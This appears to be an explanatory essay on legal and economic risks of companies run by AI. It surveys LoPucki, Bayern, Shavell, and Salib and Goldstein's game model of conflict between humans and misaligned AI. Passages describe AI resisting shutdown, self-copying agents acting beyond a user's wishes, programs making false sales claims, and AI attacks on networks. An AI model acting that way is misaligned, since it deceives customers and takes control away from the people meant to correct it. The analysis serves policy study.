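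A harmful entity might not need to make money legitimately. LoPucki believes that algorithmic entities would have their greatest advantage over human businesses in crime, and a founder who wanted to finance terrorism could give the program money. In either case, the company could do harm even if it failed at legitimate business. It would mainly spend and protect money from elsewhere, so its ability to hold a lease, launder money and keep a lasting identity would matter more than its talent for business.

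### Danger without a company

The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fits Bayern's side of the argument, since OpenAI's models carried it out without a company of their own. LoPucki's list of what a program could do without a legal entity already includes similar attacks and much larger ones.

Bayern discusses the subject in "Dangers of Artificial Intelligence", section 5.1.4 of his book. The section is part of a chapter, *The Advantages of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), whose published summary describes the objections the chapter answers as "intuitively plausible but misguided". Judging by the book's index, the section covers the precautionary principle (the idea that society should hold back a risky innovation until there is good evidence of its safety), evil robots, biased algorithms and Britain's trouble with exam grades in 2020. It also seems to cover LoPucki, terrorism, Bitcoin and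 Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

Bayern gives a short version of his answer in the book's opening chapter. After the remark about malicious AI and houses, he jokes that a conquest by house-buying would be "a relatively minor revolution", and that he can think of worse things than automating away today's landlords. His joke depends on the fact that buying a house harms nobody. It is less reassuring about a building such as the warehouse imagined above, where the concern is what the program might do inside.

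Bayern's argument that one willing collaborator is enough is stronger. A man who formed an ordinary LLC and followed the program's instructions could give it the lease, the bank account and the contracts, and could truthfully tell the bank that he owned the company. Bayern adds in his 2019 essay for an Oxford law blog that the man's formal power to change the operating agreement would make little practical difference.

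This argument is a reason to doubt the value of a ban aimed only at companies without humans. Such a ban would do little to limit a harmful program that had found a reliable human collaborator, although it would greatly limit one that could not find or keep a collaborator. If anything, the argument depends on companies being useful to a harmful program, since the collaborator is valuable largely because he can supply a company.

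Bayern is also calm partly because he doubts that human-like AI will arrive soon. In the preface to his book, he recalls an entrepreneur who told him that people would be uploading their minds within a decade. Bayern replied that the toilet in his rented Berkeley apartment didn't flush. He had reason to distrust confident predictions, but AI has advanced a great deal since 2021. This progress makes the dangers he discounted more credible, but it doesn't show that companies add much to them, because a more capable program could make better use of a company but could also manage more easily without one.

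LoPucki overstates the danger of giving a program a legal entity. He writes that neither a program without an entity nor one under human control presents "nearly so great a threat" as a program that controls an entity. He fears such an entity more than a program with a human collaborator because it would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy, but all three reasons concern the absence of humans. The company itself mainly adds access to lawful commerce, and it is hard to see why that access would make a program that could already shut down human computing many times more dangerous. His argument is stronger for harms that take time and money, such as bribery, market manipulation and the long-term financing of violence. A program can attack a computer network quickly without legal status, but it would struggle to run a front business for years without it.

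AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* describes a fictional harm of this second kind. By noon, an organisation run by AI has bought significant stakes in a dozen firms and begun trading on inside knowledge ahead of others. By the time the authorities try to intervene, it has shaken confidence in the regulator. It would be hard for a program to hold large stakes in a dozen firms without a legal person to own the shares, so here the entity adds a lot to what the AI can do. But the organisation in the story has human owners, whose names the authorities cannot discover, so a rule against companies without humans would not have stopped it.

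## What changes when no human is in control

Bayern denies that taking the human out of a company makes its software more dangerous, because one willing collaborator, human or corporate, already gives a program most of what it needs. In LoPucki's restatement of this argument, companies own most AI programs, as IBM owned Watson, and already have every right that an algorithmic entity would have. The people in charge of a company can give a program as much control as they like, and if they give it all of their control, the company is no different from an algorithmic entity. Bayern therefore saw "few systematic downsides" in allowing such entities and preferred to let people experiment before legislatures wrote new rules.

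This equivalence argument is sound as a claim about legal powers. A lease binds the landlord of a vending-machine site in the same way whether or not a human could have stopped the program from signing it. LoPucki's three answers concern restraint instead. Suppose the program finds a cheap supplier whose snacks make customers ill. An owner who had ignored the business for a year might read about it in the newspaper and empty the machines. Nobody has the power to do that in an algorithmic entity. The two companies are equally dangerous only if the owner would never step in.

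### Conscience

LoPucki expects a program to lack sympathy unless somebody builds it in. The program might understand that a plan would hurt people and still be indifferent. Almost any human in charge, however unscrupulous, would refuse to cause some kinds of harm, so a program in sole charge has more options.

This assumes a program that pursues a goal within whatever limits its makers wrote down, which was a natural assumption in 2018. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then train them to refuse harmful requests. Such a model might reject a plan that a greedy owner would accept, so not every program is ruthless. Nobody knows how well this training, or training to obey the law, would keep working in a company that ran for years without supervision.

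LoPucki's argument can still hold after this change because the founder chooses the program. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?*, a blog post about his article, quotes his conclusion that the only limits on these entities are those "the least restrictive human creator imposes". A founder who wanted a ruthless company could download an open model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A careless founder might create a ruthless company by accident by telling the program only to maximise profit. Founders can also hire ruthless people, but they cannot retrain them in the same way, and even a criminal employee may refuse to poison someone.

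### Deterrence

LoPucki's second answer is that nobody can effectively threaten an algorithmic entity. If a human-run company plans a crime, the government can threaten to imprison the person in control. If the plan is legal but repugnant, friends, relatives and colleagues can make that person's life unpleasant. People who attempt a coup or bomb a restaurant also risk their own lives, whereas an algorithmic entity would risk only what it spent on the attack. LoPucki concludes that it is impossible to deter such an entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them".

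The qualification is a large one, since most laws are about means. There is nothing wrong with a program trying to expand a vending business, as long as it doesn't sell contaminated food to do so. A penalty can affect the program's choice of means if the program has information about the rule, can predict the penalty and would lose something it needs. A simple program that reorders snacks when stocks run low can't predict penalties, so threats wouldn't affect it and officials would have to stop it as they would a faulty machine. Penalties could influence a program that plans ahead. LoPucki thinks such a program would value its own survival only as a means to some other goal, but it would need to keep the business's money, machines and computers to achieve most goals.

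Suppose the vending company has assets of $500,000 and could save $100,000 by ignoring a food recall. The program estimates a 30% chance that inspectors will find out and a court will take everything. The expected loss of $150,000 exceeds the savings, so a program whose goal is to keep the business running would obey the recall, even without a conscience or fear of prison.

Courts could impose such penalties even if no human controlled the company, since a fine takes some of its money and dissolution ends its business. In his 2014 essay, Bayern suggested that officials might enforce a judgment by breaking into the computer system running a program and seizing the digital keys to its money. He thought judges probably already had the power to issue orders against a program that had caused damage.

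The state can also threaten an algorithmic entity's human helpers with prison, even though none of them controls it. Somebody has to refill the machines, open the bank account and appear in court. Anyone who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty of it, so helpers have a reason to refuse. This protection is weaker if the program divides the work so that no helper understands the whole plan.

Prosecutors could also target the founder. LoPucki lists avoiding liability among the motives for launching an algorithmic entity. If a founder sets a general goal, such as maximising returns, and the program later commits a crime to reach it, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime. They might still bring a lesser charge of recklessly launching the program. The threat of that charge could deter a founder before the launch, but afterwards the founder can no longer change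 what the program does.

Penalties on assets don't deter a program that reaches its goal before the penalty arrives. LoPucki cites an example from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in which an AI rewarded for producing widgets might do best to commission a widget factory and then destroy itself. Similarly, a company that existed only to finance one bombing would leave a court only an empty account to seize. Prison doesn't deter a human suicide bomber either, but few humans are willing to die for a plan, while a founder could design any number of programs without a goal of surviving it.

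### Copies

Asset penalties also fail if the program can keep most of its assets out of a court's reach. Suppose the vending program divides its $500,000 equally among ten companies and uses only one of them to sell the recalled food. If a court can take only that company's $50,000, the expected loss falls to $15,000, and ignoring the recall becomes worthwhile. Human owners can divide a business the same way, with the help of limited liability, but an owner who ordered the sale could still go to prison.

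LoPucki's third answer to Bayern is that programs are much easier to copy than people. When he wrote, Delaware would register a company within an hour for $1,000, and Arizona charged $50 for an LLC at ordinary speed. Someone copying a human-run company has to recruit more people to control the copies, which takes time and is risky because people are hard to assess. Someone who instead controls all the copies personally gives a court a reason to treat them as a single business. Each copy of an algorithmic entity would be a legal person with its own rights, so an order to close one would not affect the others, some of which might be in other countries.

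He also expects the copies to cooperate without needing an agreement, as ants and bees do, because each could predict the others by examining its own code. This reasoning applies better to a program that follows fixed rules than to a present-day language model, whose answers vary with chance and with the text it is given.

If a judge would disregard the legal separation between ten companies controlled by one man, it is unclear why the judge should respect it when one program controls all ten. The shared program might be good evidence that they are one business. But the judge would first have to discover the connection, and could then act only against the companies within the court's jurisdiction.

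LoPucki's argument also assumes that the company holds a copy of the program and can afford to run more. Many businesses instead pay for access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. Such a company could copy its instructions and records, but all ten copies would depend on the same supplier, which could cut them off together. A company that had downloaded an open model would not have this weakness, though each copy would still need computing power and money.

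Copying and weak supervision can also cause trouble in companies with human owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, covers agents that ordinary organisations deploy, and the failures it examines include agent populations that replicate. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that humans have fewer opportunities to intervene when AI agents go wrong. A human owner who learns of a problem only after the agents have finished is little better than no owner at preventing it, but can shut the agents down before they repeat it.

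### The comparison with ordinary companies

Boing Boing objected that the people who run ordinary companies often show little sign of scruples or fear of prison. It argued that companies already pursue their own interests without remorse and that no government seems willing to bring the people behind corporate crime to justice, so the immunity LoPucki fears is "basically already in place". Bayern has made the comparison in friendlier terms, suggesting that conventional business organisations may be "a quaint form of artificial intelligence" because procedures control them as much as any individual does.

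Executives often escape punishment, but not always. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, spent more than a decade in custody for fraud. A large human-run company also needs many people to carry out a bad plan, and any of them may refuse, leak documents or testify. An algorithmic entity would still have workers at the vending machines, but it could do without most of the office staff, who are the most likely to know what the company is planning.

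The objection weakens LoPucki's claim that the absence of humans makes a company far more dangerous, because algorithmic entities should be compared with human-run companies as they are. But if governments punish too few executives, the obvious remedy is to punish more of them, which would never be possible with an algorithmic entity.

### Purposes that outlast their reasons

A program can also do harm by correctly following instructions that no longer serve their purpose. Bayern's 2019 essay gives the example of an organisation without members whose software awards grants to people who produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The founders might have meant to support human mathematicians, but once AI systems can easily produce such proofs, anyone with access to such a system could collect the grants until the money ran out.

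Other founders might want their instructions to outlast them for bad reasons. LoPucki imagines people leaving their wealth to an algorithmic entity that manipulates their descendants in ways the law forbids, promotes their racial prejudices or magnifies their place in history. Property law has long limited such "dead-hand control", in which owners dictate what happens to their property after they die.

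Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, acknowledges that companies can provide a way around limits on contracts. For example, courts in several states disfavour contracts that last forever, but the same states have statutes that let some organisations last forever. He wants company law to address the problem directly, says that the growing gap between an agreement and its circumstances needs more attention, and points to three remedies.

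In disputes within small companies, judges often consider what the owners reasonably expected, even if those expectations changed after the company began. One federal appeals court considered an agreement that shareholders made a century after the company's founding, even though the agreement was unenforceable. Bayern suggests that if hackers took over a company's software, a judge could use the same idea to hold that the operating agreement was never meant to give effect to the hackers' decisions. But he concedes that the doctrine of reasonable expectations may not apply directly to an organisation without identifiable owners.

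**Dissolution.** Courts can generally dissolve a company that is deadlocked, or whose controllers have committed fraud or oppressed the other owners. Bayern thinks dissolution could also help where changed circumstances have made a program's control "unproductive or even meaningless". This would extend present law, because the case of the grant-making software involves no deadlock or fraud, and courts are reluctant to close organisations that still function.

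The table of contents of Bayern's book lists a section on reformation, a doctrine that allows a court to rewrite a document that fails to record what the parties agreed. Reformation would help if a programmer had typed the wrong criterion into the grant software, but it would be less useful if the criterion was what the founders wanted and the world then changed.

Somebody also has to ask the court to act, and this is a greater weakness than any gap in the doctrines. LLC statutes give the right to seek dissolution mainly to members, and a company with no members has nobody in that position. If two companies own each other, each has a member with the right to apply, but the program makes that member's decisions, so it would have to ask a court to end its own control.

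Bayern has asked what claim outsiders could bring against a company merely because software runs it. He meant this as a defence of such companies, but it also shows how hard it would be to correct one. A supplier can sue over an unpaid bill and a customer over food poisoning, but neither can sue over the company's grants going to the wrong people.

A state can dissolve an LLC that fails to pay its fees or to name an agent who receives legal papers. Bayern notes that states do not use this power widely, and a competent program would pay its fees on time. Delaware also lets its attorney general ask a court to cancel the registration of an LLC that abuses its powers. This might apply to a company that persecuted its founder's descendants, but it would be harder to argue that the grant software had abused its powers.

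Charities are in a better position because state attorneys general can generally enforce charitable purposes, and courts can adjust a charitable trust whose original purpose has become impossible. A legislature could similarly let a public official apply to court over any company without human members. That would remove much of the danger of outdated instructions, but also some of the permanence for which founders choose these entities.

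### Competition from companies without humans

Companies could also lose human control without any founder intending it. In the conclusion that Boing Boing quotes, LoPucki lists three advantages of algorithmic entities over human-run businesses. They can act and react more quickly, they lose no knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully hold them responsible. Bayern, explaining why such entities might be useful, also says that a vending network without an owner might charge lower prices because it wouldn't have to make a profit.

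Imagine two vending companies competing for sites. At one, a manager takes two days to read each lease before the company signs it. The other lets a program sign within minutes, so it gets the best sites. The sensible response for the first company is to stop reading its leases, and then perhaps to stop checking suppliers. Each decision is lawful and probably good for business, but if every company in the trade does the same, no human will know what any of them has agreed to. The danger grows as the programs improve, because companies would keep a manager involved if the programs made expensive mistakes that a manager would catch.

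*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and votes and consumer choices might give people less influence. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, as when AI-run businesses use their wealth to influence politics. This could happen without any AI seeking power or breaking the law, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could become irreversible.

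This is a theory about where incentives lead, and the paper does not show that the process will go that far. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on the online forum LessWrong that he doubted it would happen if developers could, at little extra cost, make each AI do what its user intended. One reason to agree with him is that owners with loyal and capable AI systems could ask to be warned of the danger and have the systems protect their interests. But a loyal system might correctly advise an owner that reading the leases again would bankrupt the company. In that case, knowing about the trend wouldn't help much unless competitors agreed to slow down or a government made them.

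Greenblatt's reply also depends on each AI having a user whose intentions can change. An algorithmic entity has only its founder's original instructions, and its profits need not go to any living person. If such entities came to hold a large part of an economy, their programs would have no owners to be loyal to.

However, companies with human owners could produce most of the same result if the owners collected dividends and never looked at the business. A ban on algorithmic entities would preserve those owners' right to intervene but give them no reason to use it. Requiring a human to review certain decisions would go further, but it would put companies that complied at a disadvantage unless their competitors had to do the same.

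## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

An owner who collects the profits of an AI-run company without overseeing it might also avoid paying for the harm it does. Critics of legal status for AI expect people to put an agent in charge of a company with very little money, keep the gains if its risks pay off, and otherwise leave the victims to sue a company that can't compensate them. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports supporters' argument that limited legal standing for AI would make it easier to work out who is liable and would deter careless design.

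### A legal person as a shield

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected the same year that people would use such robots to avoid liability, and that a robot with no money and no human behind it would leave its victims without a remedy. Chesterman (2026) cites their example of a self-driving car in *From Slaves to Synths?*. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the damage, but this would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Chesterman predicts that engineers and developers will program systems to act autonomously and then disclaim control of them.

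Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives this case as an example of software promising a price its operator did not want to offer. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay. This was an easy decision because the chatbot was only part of the airline's website. If a separate company had run the chatbot, the passenger would have had to show that this company spoke for the airline.

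Bryson and her co-authors cite as a warning the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that borrowed heavily while trying to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court held that the Council alone was liable for the debts. The states later paid part of the money in a settlement, though no court had ordered them to.

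The judges in the Tin Council case had no precedent for holding states liable for the debts of such an organisation. The case is therefore a good argument against creating a new kind of legal person without saying who is behind it. It is a weaker argument against an AI-run LLC, because courts have long dealt with owners who hide behind ordinary companies.

### Why a thinly funded company takes too little care

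The economist Steven Shavell explained how a lack of money affects a person's behaviour as well as the victim's compensation. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people who are "judgment-proof", meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because that is all a court can take. Such a person will spend money on safety only if

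cost of care < reduction in the probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the assets at stake.

Suppose the vending company starts selling fresh sandwiches. A contaminated batch could injure hundreds of people and cause $50 million of harm. Laboratory tests would cost $200,000 a year and cut the annual probability of such an outbreak from 1% to 0.2%. This would reduce the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000 a year, a reduction worth twice the cost of the tests. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* calls a precaution of this kind "cost-justified".

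But if the company holds $1 million and the owner's other savings are safe, the tests reduce the owner's expected loss only from $10,000 to $2,000. The owner would be spending $200,000 to save $8,000, so the owner skips the tests.

| Assets at stake | Expected saving from the tests, per year | Do the tests pay for the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $8,000 | No |
| $10 million | $80,000 | No |
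| $25 million | $200,000 | Break even |
| $50 million | $400,000 | Yes |

The company would therefore need about $25 million in capital or insurance before testing made financial sense. These figures assume strict liability, under which a seller pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives poorer defendants a stronger incentive to be careful. Testing would then remove the owner's entire 1% risk of having to pay, so it would make financial sense at about $20 million, which is still twenty times what the company has.

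A judgment-proof owner may also run a business that should not exist. Suppose the sandwiches earn $150,000 a year before any spending on safety. Even with the tests, the cheapest way to deal with the risk, they would cost society $300,000 a year: $200,000 for the laboratory and $100,000 in expected harm. But an owner who skips the tests expects to lose only $10,000, and so keeps selling. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

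Shavell's model in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) concerns individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms. Limited liability worsens the problem in one respect, because owners can choose how much to put at stake. Somebody worth $31 million could put $1 million into the sandwich company and keep the other $30 million beyond the reach of claims against it.

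Even without malice, an AI agent instructed only to maximise the owner's return would make the same calculation and cancel the tests.

### Capital and insurance

One remedy is to require the company to hold more money. Shavell objects that a minimum level of assets excludes people who could cover the average cost of their activity but not the worst case. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out some operators who were willing to pay the $100,000. When he wrote, American states typically required no minimum capital. Delaware's 2026 draft for AI-run companies includes a capital rule, which critics dispute.

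Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people because the company pays a premium instead of holding the full sum. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, $50 million of cover for the sandwich business would cost $500,000 a year without the tests and $100,000 with them. The owner would pay for the tests because spending $200,000 on them would save $400,000 on the premium. If the sandwiches could not earn enough to pay for both the tests and the premium, the company would stop selling them.

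This works only if the insurer can see whether the company is being careful. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the owner no longer has even $1 million of the company's money at risk. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance could make people less careful in such cases. The owner also won't buy the insurance voluntarily, since the tests and premium together cost $300,000, while going without them carries an expected loss of $10,000.

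An insurer can easily check laboratory reports, but an AI agent's judgment is harder to assess, particularly if the company can change the model or its instructions overnight. However, software can record every decision it makes, which few human managers do. An insurer with access to those records might learn more about an AI-run company than about its human-run competitors, although it would still have to estimate risks with little claims history.

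Insurance also helps victims who had no chance to protect themselves. A landlord who doubts that the vending company can pay its rent may ask the owner for a personal guarantee, but customers don't ask for one when they buy a sandwich. Even a signed contract may favour the company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell legal help from AI. These companies often have limited funds, their contracts restrict what customers can claim, and proving fault may cost more than a customer could recover.

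### Disregarding the company

A court can sometimes ignore a company's separate status and make its owner pay, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil". Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) rely on this power in *How to Count AIs* to answer the shield objection. They write that limited liability "does not mean no liability", because a court may reach the owner's assets if the company has too little capital, the owner mixes its money with personal funds, or the company is a front for fraud.

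It is uncertain how often judges would pierce the corporate veil. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared the practice to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Robert Thompson's 1991 survey, which Arbel and colleagues cite, found that American courts pierced the veil in about 40% of the reported cases in which someone asked them to. Piercing can be rare overall and still succeed this often because people mostly bring such claims when the owner has behaved badly.

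Courts may not hold an owner personally liable just because a company has too little money to cover the harm it causes. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The owner had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court held that this did not by itself make him personally liable. The judges said that if the minimum was too low to protect the public, the legislature would have to raise it.

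Even a serious risk of losing the shield might not persuade the owner of the sandwich company to pay for tests. Suppose there were a 40% chance that a court would reach the owner's other $30 million. On average, $13 million would then be at stake, and the tests would save the owner $104,000 a year. That is far more than $8,000, but still less than the tests cost.

Courts have related powers over companies that try to shed a liability by moving it elsewhere. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Parent, Inc. tells software to generate profit, and the software's business ends up in a separate company, Orphan, Inc. The original company can be liable for its successor's actions, especially if the arrangement helps it evade liability. A court can also reverse transfers that a company made to keep money from its creditors.

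Victims do not need to pierce the veil if the owner personally did something wrong. Arbel and colleagues point out that a company is no defence for someone who orders wrongful conduct or carelessly creates a harmful AI system. If the owner had seen the laboratory's quotation and refused to pay, the injured customers could argue that the refusal was the owner's own negligence.

An AI manager makes a difference here because in a human-run company, somebody usually decided to skip the tests and may have to answer for it. If a program decided, the owner can say that nobody told him the food was untested. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that owners may escape liability by arguing that they did not control or foresee what their AI would do. An owner could make the same argument without a company, since the excuse comes from handing the decision to a program. A court could reply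 that the owner was careless to leave food safety to a program without checking on it, and Chesterman's proposal for strict duties of oversight would make this reply easier.

An algorithmic entity has no owner whom a court could hold liable. The court might hold a founder responsible if they withdrew to escape a known debt, but a founder who left ten years before the outbreak would probably be safe. The victims could collect only from the company's own assets.

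The company's assets may be larger than if it had an owner. A founder who has really given up the company receives no dividends, so its profits can build up until the program spends them or a court takes them. The shield objection assumes that somebody keeps the gains and avoids the losses, which describes an AI-run company with an owner much better than an algorithmic entity. The objection would apply to the entity if the founder secretly kept taking money out, or valued what the program did for reasons other than profit.

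### Acts that nobody intended

Some legal claims depend on what a person knew or wanted. Suppose the program displays a claim on the machine's screen that a laboratory tests every batch of sandwiches, because the claim increases sales. The claim is false, but no human at the company wrote or read it. Fraud generally requires a speaker who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If a manager had written the claim, both the manager and the company could be liable for fraud. Without a manager, a customer would have to persuade the court that a program can know something, or that the owner was reckless to let it write the advertisements.

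Many crimes raise the same difficulty, because American prosecutors normally prove a company's guilt through the state of mind of someone who acted for it. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss to punish the defendant, also usually require malice or a conscious disregard for other people.

Customers would still have claims that don't depend on a lie. They could argue that the company broke a promise about its food, or that it was careless about the truth. Air Canada lost on the second of these grounds. But compensation alone may leave the company with a profit. If the false claim earned an extra $10 from each of 100,000 customers, and one customer in ten demanded the money back, the company would pay $100,000 and keep $900,000. Punitive damages exist partly for cases like this.

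Bayern replies that private law should rely less on intent. Contract law already does this to a large extent, because judges ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the words, not what the speaker privately meant. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Desai and Riedl cite, describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions." They propose similar objective standards for the people who use these programs, so judges would not need to find intent in the software.

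Under an objective rule, the sandwich customers could win the remedies for fraud by showing that the claim was false and that a careful company would have checked it. If the rule applied to everyone, an honest shopkeeper who carelessly repeated a supplier's mistake could face penalties meant for liars. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the rule to statements that software makes without human review. It could also replace punitive damages in such cases with a multiple of the loss, set higher when fewer victims are likely to seek compensation.

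Bayern's reply covers private law and largely leaves out crime. Criminal liability doesn't always require intent either, as food law shows. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. The owner of an AI-run company might have such authority even after leaving every decision to the program, but an algorithmic entity has no human in that position.

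Victims may sometimes be better off if nobody intended the harm. Liability policies commonly exclude injuries that the policyholder caused on purpose, so a finding that the program had deliberately deceived its customers could give the insurer a reason not to pay. If the rules on intent were relaxed, the customers could win more easily, but the company would still have only $1 million to pay them.

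### Shell companies and untraceable agents

Companies run by humans also leave victims unpaid, as the taxi case shows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that, among developers of the most advanced AI, the largest American firms could almost certainly pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion, while many start-ups might not be able to. Those start-ups have human managers and directors. If limited liability for dangerous businesses is wrong, it is wrong for them too, and a rule that applied only to AI-run companies would miss much of the problem.

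Shell companies may nevertheless become more common if, as LoPucki argues, AI makes companies easier to copy. Arbel and colleagues think that registration and capital costs would discourage people from creating a new company for every agent. They note that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But the taxi owner found it worthwhile to create ten companies for twenty cabs, and software would make the paperwork cheaper. Their better argument is that courts should have little tolerance for owners who use new entities to escape liability, because the entities are so easy to create.

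They also argue that a company may be much better for victims than an agent nobody can trace. In their story, set in 2030, a man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant copies itself and consults programs from other suppliers, and three months later the FBI tells him his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. If every agent had to act through a registered company, investigators would at least have a name to start from and some property to seize. This is part of their case for the A-corp, a company form owned by humans and designed to be run by AIs.

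Whether a company helps the victims depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the contaminated sandwiches injure 500 people, who lose $100,000 each. If an untraceable agent sold the food, the victims would get nothing. A company with $1 million could pay them $2,000 each. But if the owner ran the machines in his own name, they could claim against his entire $31 million fortune and receive up to $62,000 each.

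A business with vending machines and leases is easy to find, so registering it as a company mainly protects its owner. The argument for registration is much stronger for online agents whose operators can hide, but an operator who wants to stay hidden has little reason to register voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues regard limited liability as an incentive to register, and suggest that the law may eventually have to require registration. But limited liability appeals to operators partly because it leaves losses with victims.

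In their view, making a human pay also achieves little when that human had no practical way to prevent the harm. This is true of its effect on precautions, but Shavell's model also includes the decision to start the business. An owner who must pay for unpreventable accidents may decide that an activity is too dangerous to begin, or wait until the technology improves.

The two sides are closer on remedies than on legal status. Chesterman opposes personhood for AI but accepts that legislatures could create corporate structures for it, if any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules for other companies. He also wants financial security for potential harms. Arbel and colleagues would let courts disregard A-corps more often if experience showed the need, and would even accept unlimited liability for their owners. Unlimited liability would put the whole $31 million at stake in the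 sandwich business, enough to make the tests worthwhile. An owner with only $5 million would still skip them, so the law would also need an insurance or capital requirement.

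## The case that legal status would make AI safer

Insurance and unlimited liability protect people only while there are courts to award damages. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that might overthrow human institutions, including the courts. They conclude that the law should let some of these systems own property, make contracts and sue. They would prefer governments to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that such a delay would work worldwide, so they ask what the law could do if dangerous systems arrive anyway.

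### A game between humans and an AI

Their argument concerns "misaligned" AI systems, which pursue goals that people do not want. One of their examples is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It would use computers that people need for other things, so people would have a reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI would have a reason to stop people from doing so, since it could find no more primes once it was off.

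A serious conflict also requires an AI that can predict what people will do and has what Salib and Goldstein call "moderate power". Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but could also lose. People can switch off a weaker one, and a far stronger one could destroy humanity at almost no risk to itself.

In their model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. To attack is to try to disempower the other side permanently. People might attack by deleting or retraining the AI, and the AI by releasing a virus or sabotaging computer networks. The table gives the payoffs, with the AI's listed first.

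| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

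The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that war destroys resources and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, including one in which both sides would choose peace if they could trust each other. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such problem to solve. Their table shows how rational parties could end up at war, but not how likely that is.

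Threats of punishment don't help in this game, because the AI already expects people to shut it down if they can, and a fine or a prison sentence would give it nothing more to fear. LoPucki also thinks nothing could deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but Salib and Goldstein believe the law could deter an AI that had something to lose.

They think a legal right not to be deleted would give the AI something, but often too little to prevent a conflict. In their example, people may make the AI work for them but may not destroy it. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. These payoffs add up to 5,000, the value of a successful attack. If an attack were worth only 3,999, that total could not give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason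 to doubt the promise not to delete it, because people would always lose something by keeping it.

### Trade as an alternative to war

A peace treaty between humans and AIs would not solve the problem, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine for a laboratory in return for computing time. If the laboratory took the design and withheld the computing time, the AI could sue, provided the law recognised its contracts. It would also need the right to own what it earned and to claim damages from anyone who destroyed it or its property.

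Salib and Goldstein add such bargains to the model. A completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without enforceable contracts, a party that takes the goods and keeps its money gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither side will risk that, so they don't trade, and each stays at 1. If contracts are enforceable, a court makes the cheat pay compensation and costs, so cheating brings only 2 and both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

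A single trade gains each side 3, while a successful attack gains 5,000. But the parties can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so an AI that expects to trade for longer than that does better by not attacking.

This makes peace possible without making it certain. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but argue that the gains from trade can become so large that both sides would settle on cooperation. Their payoffs can be used to work out how much trust this takes. If *p* is the probability that the other side will trade peacefully, and *T* is the total gain from trade, trading is better than attacking when

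*p* × *T* > *p* × 5,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000.

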